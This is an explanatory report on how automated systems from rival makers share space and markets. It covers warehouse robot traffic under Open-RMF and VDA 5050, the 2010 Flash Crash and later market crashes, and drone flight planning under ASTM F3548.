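A program called the judge, supplied by the company installing the system, then picks one. By default it treats all robots equally and picks the option with the smallest total delay, so A goes first. A site can replace this rule, for example to favour a robot on an emergency job. The judge depends on honest proposals, as Veerapaneni and colleagues' coordinator does. If B's fleet claimed that B could not get through until second 55, fitting around A would appear to delay B by 30 seconds, and A would have to wait.

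With more robots, each one plans around those before it in the list, and the negotiation can try different orders. This resembles prioritised planning, except that nobody fixes the order in advance. Three robots can be ordered in six ways, and five in 120.

If a fleet cannot fit its robot's route around a proposal, it rejects the proposal and sends back a set of routes the robot could take, usually between 10 and 200. The other fleet then has to find a route that fits with at least one of them. A fleet can also forfeit if its planner is struggling to find any solution. *Frequently Asked Questions*, published by OSRF, the foundation behind Open-RMF, acknowledges that repeated failures can lead to a real deadlock. But it argues that the robots will then be standing still, so their plans will stop going out of date and a new negotiation is almost certain to succeed.

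Not every maker lets Open-RMF fully control its robots. Brian Gerkey of Open Robotics, which developed the software, said makers had provided very limited information, whether for technical reasons or because they were unwilling, according to Robotics 24/7's *Open-RMF Addresses Growing Robotics Interoperability Needs*. Open-RMF therefore accepts three levels of cooperation. With "full control", it can choose a robot's path. With "traffic light", it can only pause and resume the robot. With "read only", it receives reports but cannot give commands.

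OSRF's *RMF Core Overview* allows at most one read-only fleet in any shared space. Other robots can make way for one fleet that never yields, but if there are two, nobody can make either yield to the other. This limits the MassRobotics standard, because *Traffic Management Interfaces for the Next Generation*, a design proposal for Open-RMF, would connect robots that follow the standard as read-only participants. If two makers supported only that standard, their fleets could not safely share a space under the current rule.

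### A collision and a deadlock under Open-RMF

An adapter also has to report accurately what its robots are doing. In *How to avoid robots collision and deadlock?*, Stella asked the Open-RMF developers for help in April 2023 after writing a new adapter. The demonstration adapter gave a robot one waypoint at a time, but Stella's robots needed the whole list at once. With the new adapter, two robots collided and deadlocked more often than with the demonstration adapter. Both robots apparently used the same new adapter, so this was not a clash between makers.

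In one test the robots collided at a waypoint called P17. Stella wondered whether inaccurate arrival estimates were the cause, for example if the adapter predicted five seconds and the robot took three. A maintainer who posts as mxgrey doubted it, because one robot should wait until the other is out of the way, whatever the estimate. mxgrey suspected that the adapter was reporting the wrong waypoint, or reporting that a robot had finished its route before it got there. Open-RMF would then treat the conflict as over and let the other robot proceed. mxgrey had not confirmed this and was still asking whether Stella could reproduce the collision in a simulation.

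Giving robots all their waypoints at once may have made such errors more dangerous. A robot that has only its next waypoint stops there if nothing further arrives, but one with the whole list keeps driving unless a pause command reaches it in time. *Traffic Management Interfaces for the Next Generation* warns that pausing a robot too late can let it go too far and cause a deadlock, while pausing it too early can leave it blocking another robot.

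Stella also asked about increasing the clearance around each robot to three metres. The maintainer, mxgrey, replied that this would probably restrict traffic so much that negotiations would fail entirely. mxgrey added that Open-RMF prevents conflicts between planned routes, while each robot has to use its own sensors to prevent physical collisions.

The deadlock had a different cause. Robot A had to go from P13 to P14, and robot B from P14 to P13. Stella expected both to move aside first, but neither did. Open-RMF's schedule covered each robot only until it reached its goal. Each robot could therefore plan to wait where it was until the other arrived and disappeared from the schedule. OSRF expects negotiation to succeed when robots are standing still, as these were, but they remained stuck.

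The maintainer advised putting destinations at dead ends, far enough from the lanes that a parked robot doesn't block others. Čáp and colleagues' condition for a valid infrastructure serves the same purpose. Open-RMF has since gained a reservation system for destinations, which sends a robot to a parking spot if another robot has already claimed the place it needs.

According to the 2024 talk, dense warehouses were outside Open-RMF's original scope. Its developers want to support them in future and are now rebuilding the system in six stages, starting with central traffic planning and ending with negotiation between independently developed traffic systems.

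### One fleet control for every maker's robots

Under the VDA 5050 standard, a single program called the fleet control (the master control in earlier versions) makes the traffic decisions. It sends orders to every maker's robots and receives their reports. The robots work out their own positions and steer themselves. VDA, the German car industry association, develops the standard with the engineering association VDMA. The current version, 3.0.0, dates from March 2026.

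An order contains a route made up of nodes and edges. The fleet control divides the route into a "base", which the robot may drive, and a "horizon", which it may not drive yet. VDA gives this example:

| Message | Base, released | Horizon, not released |
|---|---|---|
| First order | f, d, g | b, h |
| Update | g, b, h | i |

After the first order, the robot may drive as far as g and must stop there if no update arrives. The update repeats g so the robot can check that the new part of the route joins the old one. The fleet control can change the horizon at any time but cannot change the base, because a message over a wireless network may arrive late or never. A robot that loses its connection still drives to the last released node, so the fleet control should release only the parts of a route that the robot can safely drive without further contact.

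Releasing a route in parts can prevent a deadlock. Suppose a second robot, from another maker, is at h and must drive through b into a side aisle, k. If the fleet control releases the first robot's whole route at once, that robot can reach b while the second is still at h. Each then blocks the other. To avoid this, the fleet control keeps the first robot at g and releases b and k to the second. When the second robot reports that it has cleared b, the fleet control releases b and h to the first.

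The fleet control can itself cause a deadlock if it releases too little of a route at once. If it released b to the first robot but not h, that robot would stop at b and trap the second one. The fleet control would then have to cancel the order and send the first robot back. It should release a route only up to a point where the robot can wait without blocking anyone. This leaves some floor empty, and robots may have to brake when the next release is late. A robot that is running out of base can request more.

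VDA 5050 lists detecting and resolving deadlocks among the fleet control's minimum functions, but does not specify how to do this or set rules for routing, priority or congestion. Two fleet controls can therefore both send valid orders while the robots under one jam far more often than those under the other. The standard also leaves out acceptance procedures, so it contains no conformance test that would reveal the difference.

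Version 3.0 of VDA 5050 is the first to account for key features of robots that plan their own paths, according to VDA (2026). These robots must now report their planned path and when they expect to reach nearby points on it. In some zones they also need permission to change their path. But robots do not have to support every type of zone, so the fleet control system may have to use zones for some robots and fixed routes for others in the same aisle.

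Makers have to keep up with the changes too. In July 2025 the American maker Seegrid said it was on track for full compliance with VDA 5050 in 2026 (Edwards, 2025, *Seegrid supports VDA5050 to enable interoperability for modern industrial automation environments*). Version 3.0 of the standard came out the following March, and VDA warns that major versions typically break compatibility with older ones.

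### The Delft simulation

Rathi's thesis proposes one way for a fleet control to avoid deadlocks. Its program finds the shortest route for each new job and compares it with the routes of vehicles already moving. It checks for four kinds of conflict: two vehicles reaching one node at about the same time, sharing a stretch in the same direction, sharing a stretch in opposite directions, or arriving at the same final node together. If it finds one, it removes the conflicting edges from the map and replans the route. It then sends the route as a VDA 5050 order.

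Suppose a moving vehicle will reach a node after 20 metres and a new one would reach it after 21. If the program requires a two-metre gap because of the vehicles' size, it sends the new vehicle another way.

Rathi tested the program in a simulated warehouse of 45 by 25 nodes, one metre apart. Vehicles drove at one metre per second, and simulations lasted 600 seconds. The first of three case studies used vehicles of one size. The second added longer vehicles that take up two cells, or three when turning. The third added a cleaning robot. Rathi watched the simulations and saw no deadlocks. The thesis also reports that the method increased the number of jobs completed.

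Rathi acknowledges that the layout made this easier because it always offered another route. In a corridor with no way around, the program would have no other route to switch to. Rathi also expected rerouting to cause more deadlocks than waiting when there were many vehicles, since detours add to congestion. The different makers existed only in the simulation, and one program planned for all the vehicles. The results are therefore evidence about the planning method, but not about how reliably real products from different makers follow VDA 5050 orders.

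### An international standard

On 14 October 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO 21423, an international standard for communication between industrial mobile robots, fleet managers and other equipment such as lifts and automatic doors. Work on it began in July 2023, according to *Robotics*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. VDA 5050 covers only the link between robots and a single fleet control, so the wider scope of ISO 21423 could help sites where each maker keeps its own fleet manager.

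ISO 21423 contains no navigation or safety requirements, so a site still needs another way to decide which robot goes first. The standard applies only to workplaces closed to the public and excludes medical uses, so it largely does not cover the hospitals for which Singapore funded Open-RMF.

### Why makers resist central control

Makers have commercial reasons to keep their robots tied to their own fleet managers. Many have spent heavily on their own systems, and a customer who can connect any robot to any fleet manager can more easily replace a maker's robots. *What is the VDA 5050?*, from KIT, the German research institute that leads the standard's development, argues that makers also gain access to more customers. This argument is most persuasive for a small maker that wants to sell to warehouses where a larger rival is established, and less so for the rival, which has more to lose.

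Another objection is that central control wastes the abilities of robots that can find their own way around obstacles. Open-RMF's developers admit that they have treated such robots much like vehicles on fixed tracks, which makes the robots less efficient and limits how well they avoid obstacles. The developers now propose letting each robot choose its own path within a safe area that shrinks or grows as other robots move. KIT responds to similar doubts about VDA 5050 by saying that the standard suits all types of mobile robot and that version 3.0 concentrates on those that navigate freely. The zones and reported paths support this to some extent, but a robot that needs permission to change its path may still lose time waiting for a reply.

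Liability is harder to deal with. A maker that has promised a customer reliable service may refuse to depend on a computer it shares with a competitor. Open-RMF addresses this by letting each company run its part of the system on its own machines. VDA 5050 can't, because it has one fleet control direct every maker's robots. The standard also doesn't divide responsibility among the site's operator, the robot makers and the fleet control supplier, so their contracts have to settle who pays if a bad release leaves two robots stuck for an hour.

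## The stock market Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs from rival firms have long shared a message format and a rule for whose order trades first on electronic exchanges, both of which most mixed warehouses lack. The order with the better price trades first or, at equal prices, the earlier order. Even so, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in minutes and recovered almost as quickly, and some shares briefly traded for a cent. The programs belonged to many firms and had different designs, and the ones that mattered most seem to have done what their owners built them to do.

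### Order books, fast traders and futures

An order book is an exchange's list of unfilled offers to buy and sell, sorted by price. Suppose the highest bidder will take 100 shares at $10.00 and the next will take 200 at $9.99. Someone who sells 300 shares at once gets $10.00 each for 100 of them and $9.99 each for the rest, and uses up both offers. The book's depth is the quantity waiting in it, and a sale moves the price further when the depth is small.

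Market makers offer to buy and to sell at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices. They let investors who arrive at different moments trade without waiting for each other, and they try to own very little at the end of the day. High-frequency traders, or fast traders, use programs that react within thousandths of a second and earn a little on each of many trades. Many of them do much the same job as market makers but have no duty to keep trading.

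A stock index future is a contract whose value follows a share index. The E-mini, which trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and one contract was worth about $55,000 that day. A fund called SPY follows the same index and trades like a share. Arbitrageurs keep the prices of the two aligned by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, so a fall in the E-mini normally spreads to SPY and the 500 shares within moments.

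### From 2:32 to 3 p.m.

Staff of the two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report in September 2010. Most of this account comes from the edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

Worries about Greek debt had unsettled the market since the morning, and buyers were already withdrawing. Offers to buy in the E-mini's order book fell from about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation.

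At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The report did not name the company, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also considered price and time, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time it sold 75,000 in about 20 minutes.

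| Time in New York, p.m. | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company's program starts selling. |
| 2:40 | Offers to buy are down to about 15,000 contracts. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Fast traders, who have accumulated about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. The E-mini falls by 3 per cent. Arbitrageurs buy it and sell SPY, which falls as far. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but end up with only about 200 more than before. The price drops another 1.7 per cent. |
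| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of offers to buy remain. The exchange stops trading in the E-mini for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon starts to rise. |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Hundreds of individual shares and funds collapse and recover. |
| 2:51 | The fund company's program finishes. |

The exchange's automatic safeguard triggered the five-second stop. It paused trading when a chain of orders was about to push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points either way. During the stop, traders could send, change and cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them. It then reopened with an auction like the one that starts the trading day. Programs can react well within five seconds, and enough buyers responded to halt the fall. The regulators took this as evidence that pauses work, which is plausible, though nobody can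 know what the price would have done without one.

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy had built pauses into their trading programs, and the sudden fall in the index triggered these pauses. Staff then had to decide whether to restart. The firms told Berman's colleagues, who interviewed them for weeks, that they had been reaching their risk limits and could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. They couldn't trade on wrong data, and they did not necessarily want to trade even if the data were right.

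Shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23 per cent one minute and 36 per cent the next, then rose by more than 25 per cent in five minutes. Berman calculated that $25 million of buying when they were down 23 per cent would have prevented the further fall.

In some shares only stub quotes were left. These were prices, such as one cent or $100,000, that market makers entered to meet a formal duty to quote and never expected to trade at. An order to sell at any price was filled at a stub quote. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price, and the exchanges later cancelled them all.

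A firm's private trading pause is a sensible precaution if other firms keep trading. But when many firms pause together, they remove the buyers that each was counting on. Cars with separate emergency stops jammed for a similar reason in Wang and colleagues' simulations.

### How selling by volume can feed itself

Traders tie the size of their sales to trading volume because a busy market can usually absorb more. This rule fails when the volume comes from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. The following numbers are invented to show the mechanism.

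At first, 10,000 contracts trade each minute. Trades unrelated to the program's selling account for 8,200. The program sells 9 per cent of 10,000, or 900 contracts. Each of these trades twice, once when a fast trader buys it and again when the fast trader sells it to an investor who wants to keep it. That makes 1,800 trades, so the total stays at 10,000.

Then most of those investors leave, and only 500 contracts a minute go to buyers who will hold them. Fast traders resell contracts to one another, so each contract the program sells now leads to 12 trades instead of two.

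| Invented minute | Program sells | Total volume | Contracts stuck with fast traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 900 | 19,000 | 400 |
| 2 | 1,710 | 28,720 | 1,610 |
| 3 | 2,585 | 39,218 | 3,695 |
| 4 | 3,530 | 50,555 | 6,725 |

By the fourth minute, the program is selling almost four times as fast as before, and there are fewer buyers. If fast traders will not hold more than about 4,000 contracts, they have to start selling during that minute, and the price falls.

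Let m be the number of trades that each contract from the program causes. Then

next minute's volume = 8,200 + 0.09 × m × this minute's volume

If 0.09 × m is below 1, the volume settles at 8,200/(1 − 0.09m). If it is above 1, meaning m exceeds about 11, the volume grows until something stops it, as the two Amazon booksellers' prices did. The rule does harm well before that point. With m at 6, the volume settles at about 17,800 and the program sells 1,600 contracts a minute instead of 900.

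Either a minimum price or a maximum selling speed would have limited the damage. Testing the program on recorded market data would probably not have shown the need for these limits, because recorded trading volume does not respond to the program's own sales.

The official figures support part of this story, since the program did speed up as volume rose. But it sold only about 35,000 contracts before 2:45, roughly 2,700 a minute, and the other 40,000 in the next six minutes, at about 6,700 a minute, while the price was climbing. Fast selling therefore pushed the price down only when there were too few buyers, and the program had no way to detect that shortage. The order book near the current price gave no warning either. Berman reported that depth there stayed stable while the offers further down disappeared.

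### Four explanations

The official report attributes the crash to the large sale and other programs' response to it. Three other explanations give a larger role to the fast traders, the link between markets, or a trader in London who was placing false orders. The explanations conflict less than the headlines suggested, and the available data can settle some of the disagreements.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), had a record of every E-mini trade with the accounts on both sides. Using data from the three previous days, they identified the 16 most active accounts that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts, and called them High Frequency Traders. On 6 May these accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the total stayed below 6,000 even with the slower market makers included. Long-term sellers sold about 30,000 contracts more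 than long-term buyers bought. Whoever started the selling, the High Frequency Traders and market makers could not have held that many contracts without exceeding their own limits.

The study also compared the accounts' holdings with the price second by second. The fast traders tended to buy while the price was rising and sell while it was falling, and they did so in the same way during the crash as on the calm days. The slower market makers usually did the opposite, but their behaviour changed during the crash. A firm watching its own fast program on 3, 4 and 5 May would therefore have seen much the same trading pattern as on the 6th.

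Fast traders could still have made the crash worse without changing their behaviour, because the same trading can do more harm in a thinner market. The 2011 version of the paper concluded that they had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The published version is more cautious and says that its comparison cannot show whether their trades moved the price or responded to it. Berman took a similar view of the share markets, saying that fast traders did not directly cause the wave of selling but "did ride that wave down".

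Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, argue that arbitrage between markets broke down. Without arbitrageurs to pass the selling from the E-mini on to SPY and the 500 shares, a large seller depends on the few buyers in Chicago. According to INSEAD Knowledge's summary, prices on different markets had drifted apart just before the crash, and the shares whose link broke first also crashed first.

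The official report seems to contradict this, since it describes arbitrageurs buying E-minis and selling shares all the way down. But it relied partly on interviews for that account, and Berman said that the SEC generally examined share trading minute by minute. The link could have worked for most of the four minutes and failed in the last seconds, which minute-by-minute figures would miss. Kirilenko and colleagues found that most of the excess selling went to traders who were probably selling shares in exchange, but they cannot settle the question either because their records cover only the E-mini. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive, and the order of events does not show whether broken arbitrage caused the crash or arbitrageurs left because those shares were already hard to trade.

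Menkveld and Yueshen examined the orders placed by the fund company's program and found that about half were market orders, which trade immediately at whatever price is available. This contradicts Nanex, a company that sells market data, which argued that the program only posted its own offers and waited. A program like that would have pushed the price down far less directly.

The fourth explanation came in April 2015, when American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao with spoofing, which means misleading other traders with orders one intends to cancel. Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. His program placed large offers to sell slightly above the current price and moved them away whenever the price came near. Other programs that read the order book would have overestimated how many traders wanted to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016.

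Sarao's plea establishes that his orders were deceptive but not that they caused the crash. He had used similar tactics on many other days, and on 6 May his program was no longer running by about 2:40 p.m., before the steepest fall. The records used by Kirilenko and colleagues can't be used to test the accusation, because they contain only completed trades and a spoofer's false orders never trade. Economists who examined the entire order book at millisecond resolution thought it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash. The orders may still have added to the imbalance in a market short of buyers.

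The shortage of lasting buyers is the best-supported part of the explanation, because it appears in both the order book and the trading accounts. The large sale explains the timing reasonably well. It is uncertain how much the fast traders and the broken link contributed, and it will probably remain so because there is only one such day to study.

### Price spikes lasting less than a second

In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) claimed that small crashes of this kind happened all the time. They searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 and found more than 18,000 moves in which the price ticked at least ten times in one direction and changed by more than 0.8 per cent within 1.5 seconds. The shape of the data changed for events shorter than roughly a second, about the time a person needs to react, and the researchers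 took this as a sign that machines were interacting without people. They supported this interpretation with a model in which many programs share a few strategies and so crowd into the same trade.

A spike is too fast for anyone to make a decision while it happens, but a single program could have caused it. Suppose there are offers to buy 100 shares of a company at every cent from $10.00 down to $9.90. One order to sell 1,100 shares trades at all 11 prices. The price ticks down ten times and falls by 1 per cent, which meets the definition of a spike even though no other program has responded.

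In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) found that such crashes were common and attributed most of those they studied to intermarket sweep orders. A trader can send these orders to several exchanges at once, and each exchange fills its order without checking for better prices elsewhere. If this explanation is right, the rules for such orders and the thin order books on separate exchanges matter more than machines reacting to one another.

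Brogaard and colleagues (2018), in *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, studied who traded during sudden price moves on the Nasdaq exchange. On average, fast traders slowed falls by buying from those who wanted to sell. They did less of this when several shares moved sharply at once, which fits what happened in 2010. Showing that a spike came from an interaction between firms requires a record of one firm's order followed by another firm's response. Price data don't include this, so the 18,000 spikes are evidence of fast trading in thin markets but only weak evidence of machines setting one another off.

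### Pauses and price bands

The first remedy after the crash, introduced in June 2010, was a trading pause shared by every American exchange. If a large company's share price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in that share stopped on all of them for five minutes. This addressed the problem of private pauses, which Berman compared to a stadium where half the crowd is standing and half is sitting. During a shared pause, nobody trades against an empty order book. The rule halted trading in about a dozen shares in its first few months.

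The trading pause had a weakness, because it began only after a price had moved too far. Price bands, which the exchanges phased in from 2013 under the name limit up–limit down, prevent the extreme trade. For most large companies the band runs from 5 per cent below to 5 per cent above the average price of the last five minutes. If the average is $40, nobody can trade below $38 or above $42. If the lowest offer to sell stays at $38 for 15 seconds without attracting enough buyers, trading stops for five minutes and resumes with an auction. The one-cent trades of 2010 could not happen under this rule. Regulators also banned stub quotes and tightened the older rule that halts the whole market. That rule was not triggered on 6 May, but it now takes effect when the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent in a day.

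A band can also keep a share's price wrong. If a company announces terrible news and its shares are now worth 30 per cent less, the price has to fall through several bands and pauses before it is right. The problem could get worse as American exchanges prepare for trading around the clock. At an SEC meeting on the subject in September 2026, participants warned that proposed price limits could leave shares trading at unrealistic values (Clancy, 2026, *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned*).

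### 24 August 2015

The bands had their first severe test on a Monday morning, when a slump in Chinese shares spread to New York. Exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds more than a thousand times that day, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which, like SPY, hold a basket of shares.

An arbitrageur prices such a fund by adding up the value of the shares it holds. If the fund is cheaper than this basket of shares, the arbitrageur buys the fund and sells the shares, which brings the two prices together. That morning, many shares opened late, and others stopped trading when they hit their price bands. Arbitrageurs could neither value the baskets nor sell the shares in them, so many stepped back from trading the funds. The funds then fell further than the shares they held justified, hit their own bands and stopped trading as well. One large fund that follows the S&P 500 briefly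 fell by about a quarter, while the index was down about 5 per cent.

The bands also slowed the recovery. Suppose a fund worth $100 reopens after a halt at $70, with a band of 10 per cent. If buyers return quickly, the price reaches $77 and trading stops for five minutes. It stops again at about $85 and at about $93. The fund is paused for at least 15 minutes before it returns to $100, and nobody can use it to price or hedge anything else during those pauses.

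The halts that morning were a case of cascading congestion. Each halt was based on only one share or fund, but the damage came from the connections between them. The bands were not the only cause, because the late openings alone would have made many funds hard to price, and some halts probably prevented worse trades. The exchanges now extend a halt if the auction can't match enough buyers and sellers within a reasonable price range, and they widen the range each time, so that a fund is less likely to reopen at $70 and start the sequence again.

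### The cryptocurrency crash of October 2025

On 10 October 2025 the American government announced new tariffs on Chinese imports, and cryptocurrency prices collapsed. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) reports that exchanges forcibly closed over $19 billion of positions in 24 hours. The data company Amberdata counted $9.89 billion over 14 hours, 70 per cent of it in 40 minutes.

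Many of these traders had bought with borrowed money. If the price falls so far that a trader's deposit may not cover the loss, the exchange's program automatically sells the position. The sale lowers the price, which can trigger the forced sale of another trader's position. Each exchange runs its own program with its own rules, while many firms' trading programs buy and sell at the same time.

Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, measured how strongly this loop ran on Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every forced sale. The paper uses the branching ratio, which is the value of further forced sales that each dollar of forced selling directly causes. If $100 million of forced selling lowers the price by half a per cent, and that fall forces another $20 million of sales, the ratio is 0.2. The next rounds bring $4 million, then $0.8 million, and the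 total is 100/(1 − 0.2) = $125 million. If the ratio were above 1, each round would be larger than the last.

The ratio on Hyperliquid was only about 0.1 to 0.2 throughout, so the crash was not a runaway chain of forced sales on that exchange. Garcia Seuma attributes its severity to the size of the shock, the number of positions in its path and the withdrawal of buyers. A given sale moved prices on Hyperliquid three to nine times as far as usual. This is more like the emptying order book of 2010 than the popular picture of a chain reaction. But the measurement leaves out forced sales on other exchanges, which a fall on Hyperliquid may have helped to trigger.

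The exchange's safeguards also kept the ratio down. Its backstop took over 63 per cent of the forced selling outside the order book, where it could not push the price down further. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that Hyperliquid also closed about $2.05 billion of positions in five minutes by auto-deleveraging, in which an exchange closes winning traders' positions when the losers can't pay. This removes sales from the order book, but a trader who held the winning position as protection against losses elsewhere suddenly loses that protection. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* advises firms to check these rules before they rely on an exchange for hedging. It also notes that stock markets built circuit breakers after their own flash crashes, while practices still differ among crypto exchanges.

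Prices did not provide an early warning of the crash. The companion paper, *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), tested whether prices became more sluggish beforehand, as systems near a tipping point often do. They did so in only four of 39 versions of the test.

### Rules for trading programs

Since 2011, regulators have also required American brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange, and to block those that exceed a customer's credit limit or look like mistakes in price or size. These checks catch malfunctioning programs, but they would probably not have caught the fund company's program in 2010, because the company intended to sell $4.1 billion of futures and the program split the sale into many orders that each looked ordinary.

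The European Union has gone further since 2018 by requiring firms to test a trading algorithm before using it and to pass a conformance test, which checks that the program works properly with the exchange's system. Firms must also show that their systems can handle twice the highest message traffic of the past six months, and must be able to cancel all their orders at once. The CFTC proposed its own detailed rules in 2015 but dropped them in 2020 in favour of general principles.

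A program that sells 9 per cent of recent volume could easily pass the conformance and traffic tests. European firms must also ensure that their algorithms do not contribute to disorderly trading. That rule addresses the problem more directly, but a realistic test would need to include the responses of competitors' programs. Firms keep those secret, so the designers of a simulated market can only guess at them. An exchange could require every program that sells by volume to have a price limit or a maximum speed, which needs no knowledge of competitors' programs. Some large sales would then take longer, and the seller would bear the risk of the price falling in the meantime.

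In August 2026, India's market regulator, SEBI, introduced a closing auction, in which orders collect for several minutes and then trade at a single price. After turbulent sessions, the head of the National Stock Exchange, Ashishkumar Chauhan, blamed the algorithms and said that traders should retrain them instead of asking SEBI to change the auction (Lai, 2026, *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil*).

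SEBI changed the auction the following week. Under the new rules, most of which take effect on 7 December 2026, traders cannot cancel market orders after the first few minutes, and the auction ends at a random moment between 3:38 and 3:40 p.m. (IANS, *SEBI revises closing auction timings, retains 30-minute VWAP for expiry-day settlement*, 2026). Both changes make it harder for a trader to place a large order and withdraw it at the last second, after other programs have reacted to it.

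SEBI had also proposed to stop publishing a running estimate of the index during the auction. Feroze Azeez, a wealth manager, told the Press Trust of India that this would reduce volatility caused by orders that had not yet traded. Programs that followed the estimate were partly following one another's unfilled orders. Similarly, the fund company's program in 2010 had followed trading volume that its own sales helped to create.

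## Delivery drones of competing companies in one airspace

Wing, Flytrex, Zipline and Amazon deliver meals and small parcels by drone in the United States, and competing companies' drones now fly over the same neighbourhoods in parts of the Dallas area. Before take-off, each company's software compares its planned flights with its competitors' plans, following a shared standard called ASTM F3548. No air traffic controller directs the drones, so the companies have to work out the sequence of flights among themselves, whereas a stock exchange puts rival firms' orders in sequence on its own computers.

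### Why controllers cannot direct each drone

An air traffic controller follows aircraft on a screen and talks to their pilots by radio, so one person can handle perhaps a dozen or two at a time. Delivery drones have no pilot on board and fly below 400 feet (about 120 metres), where buildings and hills often hide them from radar.

There could also be far too many drones. InterUSS, an open-source project that writes drone traffic management software, estimated how much computing power a country like the United States would need. Its *Kubernetes deployment* assumes 18.6 flights a second, or about 1.6 million a day, while American air traffic controllers handle roughly 45,000 a day. The estimate includes hobby flights and assumes that every commercial drone pilot makes 100 flights a month, so it may be much too high. But even a tenth of that number would be more than three times what controllers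 handle now.

NASA therefore developed unmanned aircraft system (UAS) traffic management, or UTM, a system that would not burden existing air traffic controllers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) keeps its authority over the airspace, while private companies called service suppliers exchange flight plans. A delivery company can act as its own supplier or hire one.

UTM keeps drones apart in two stages. Before take-off, suppliers make sure no two plans put drones in the same place at the same time. In flight, a drone may still have to avoid something that wasn't in any plan. According to FLARM's *Why a federated U-space architecture may be a bad idea*, flight approval deals with conflicts minutes to hours ahead, and collision avoidance with those only seconds to minutes ahead. ASTM F3548 covers the planning stage and leaves avoidance to other systems.

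### How a supplier plans a flight

ASTM F3548, *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), represents a flight as a chain of boxes in the air. Each box has a start time, the earliest moment the drone could enter it, and an end time, the latest moment it could leave. A drone flying at 15 metres a second needs 20 seconds to cross a box 300 metres long. If wind or a late departure could shift its arrival by ten seconds either way, the supplier claims the box for 40 seconds. Two plans conflict if a box from one and a box from the other share at least one point and their times overlap.

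Boxes suit a mixed fleet because only the supplier that draws them has to know how accurately the drone flies. A company with a more precise drone can claim smaller boxes. In this example, however, half the reserved time is margin, during which the box is empty.

A supplier consults a shared directory to find out who else plans to fly nearby. According to InterUSS's *USS to USS Discovery and Synchronization*, the directory records only roughly where each flight will be, as cells on a map, and which supplier to contact about it. Open-RMF's schedule for warehouse robots, by contrast, holds every robot's route. The supplier then fetches the exact boxes from that competitor and compares them with its own. Because the cells are coarse, the directory sometimes lists flights that are close but don't overlap, but it never misses one that does.

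Every registered plan also has a version number, which changes whenever the plan does. The supplier gets this number along with the boxes. When it registers its own plan, it has to submit the current version number of every plan the directory lists nearby, to prove that it has seen them all. The directory rejects the new plan if any number is missing or out of date.

### Two suppliers filing a second apart

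The version numbers matter most when two suppliers plan at nearly the same time. In a hypothetical example, suppliers A and B both want to send a drone over a park at noon. Supplier C already has a flight nearby, and the plan for that flight has version number c7.

| Seconds after 11:50 a.m. | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | A asks the directory about the airspace over the park. The directory lists C's flight. |
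| 0.4 | A fetches C's boxes and the number c7, and starts checking for conflicts. |
| 1.0 | B asks about the same airspace and gets the same answer, since A has not registered a plan yet. |
| 1.3 | B fetches C's boxes and c7, and finds no conflict. |
| 1.6 | B submits its plan with c7. The directory registers the plan, which gets the number b1. |
| 1.8 | A submits its plan with c7. The directory refuses it and lists B's flight as missing. |
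| 2.2 | A fetches B's boxes and b1, and finds that both drones would be over the park at noon. |

A now has to choose another route or time. The airspace goes to the supplier that registers first, and B registered before A did, even though A had asked first. If A had finished its check half a second sooner, B would have been refused instead.

The directory would have refused A's plan even if the two drones were going to pass on opposite sides of the park, because it does not have the exact boxes. A would then have fetched b1, found no conflict and submitted the same plan again. Such repeats take little time on a quiet day.

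The directory cannot detect when a supplier fetches every plan but compares them incorrectly. Conformance tests are supposed to catch this before a supplier joins. The FAA's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template* requires suppliers that check for conflicts to submit a report from an accepted automated test system. InterUSS also tests the directory, for example by trying to register a plan with a version number missing and checking that the directory refuses it.

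Planning the whole flight in advance also prevents deadlock among drones that keep to their plans. Each drone claims all its boxes before it takes off, which removes the hold-and-wait condition. Reserving the whole corridor removed the same condition for the hospital robots.

### Priorities and drones that leave their plans

Regulators can define priority levels for urgent flights, for example to place a drone carrying a defibrillator above one carrying a meal. According to DroneUp, a drone delivery company, a supplier must plan a flight around all higher-priority flights but can plan it through lower-priority ones, even those already in the air. The operator of the lower-priority flight gets a notification and has to move its flight. Regulators also decide whether plans at the same priority level may overlap. If they may not, the plan registered first takes precedence.

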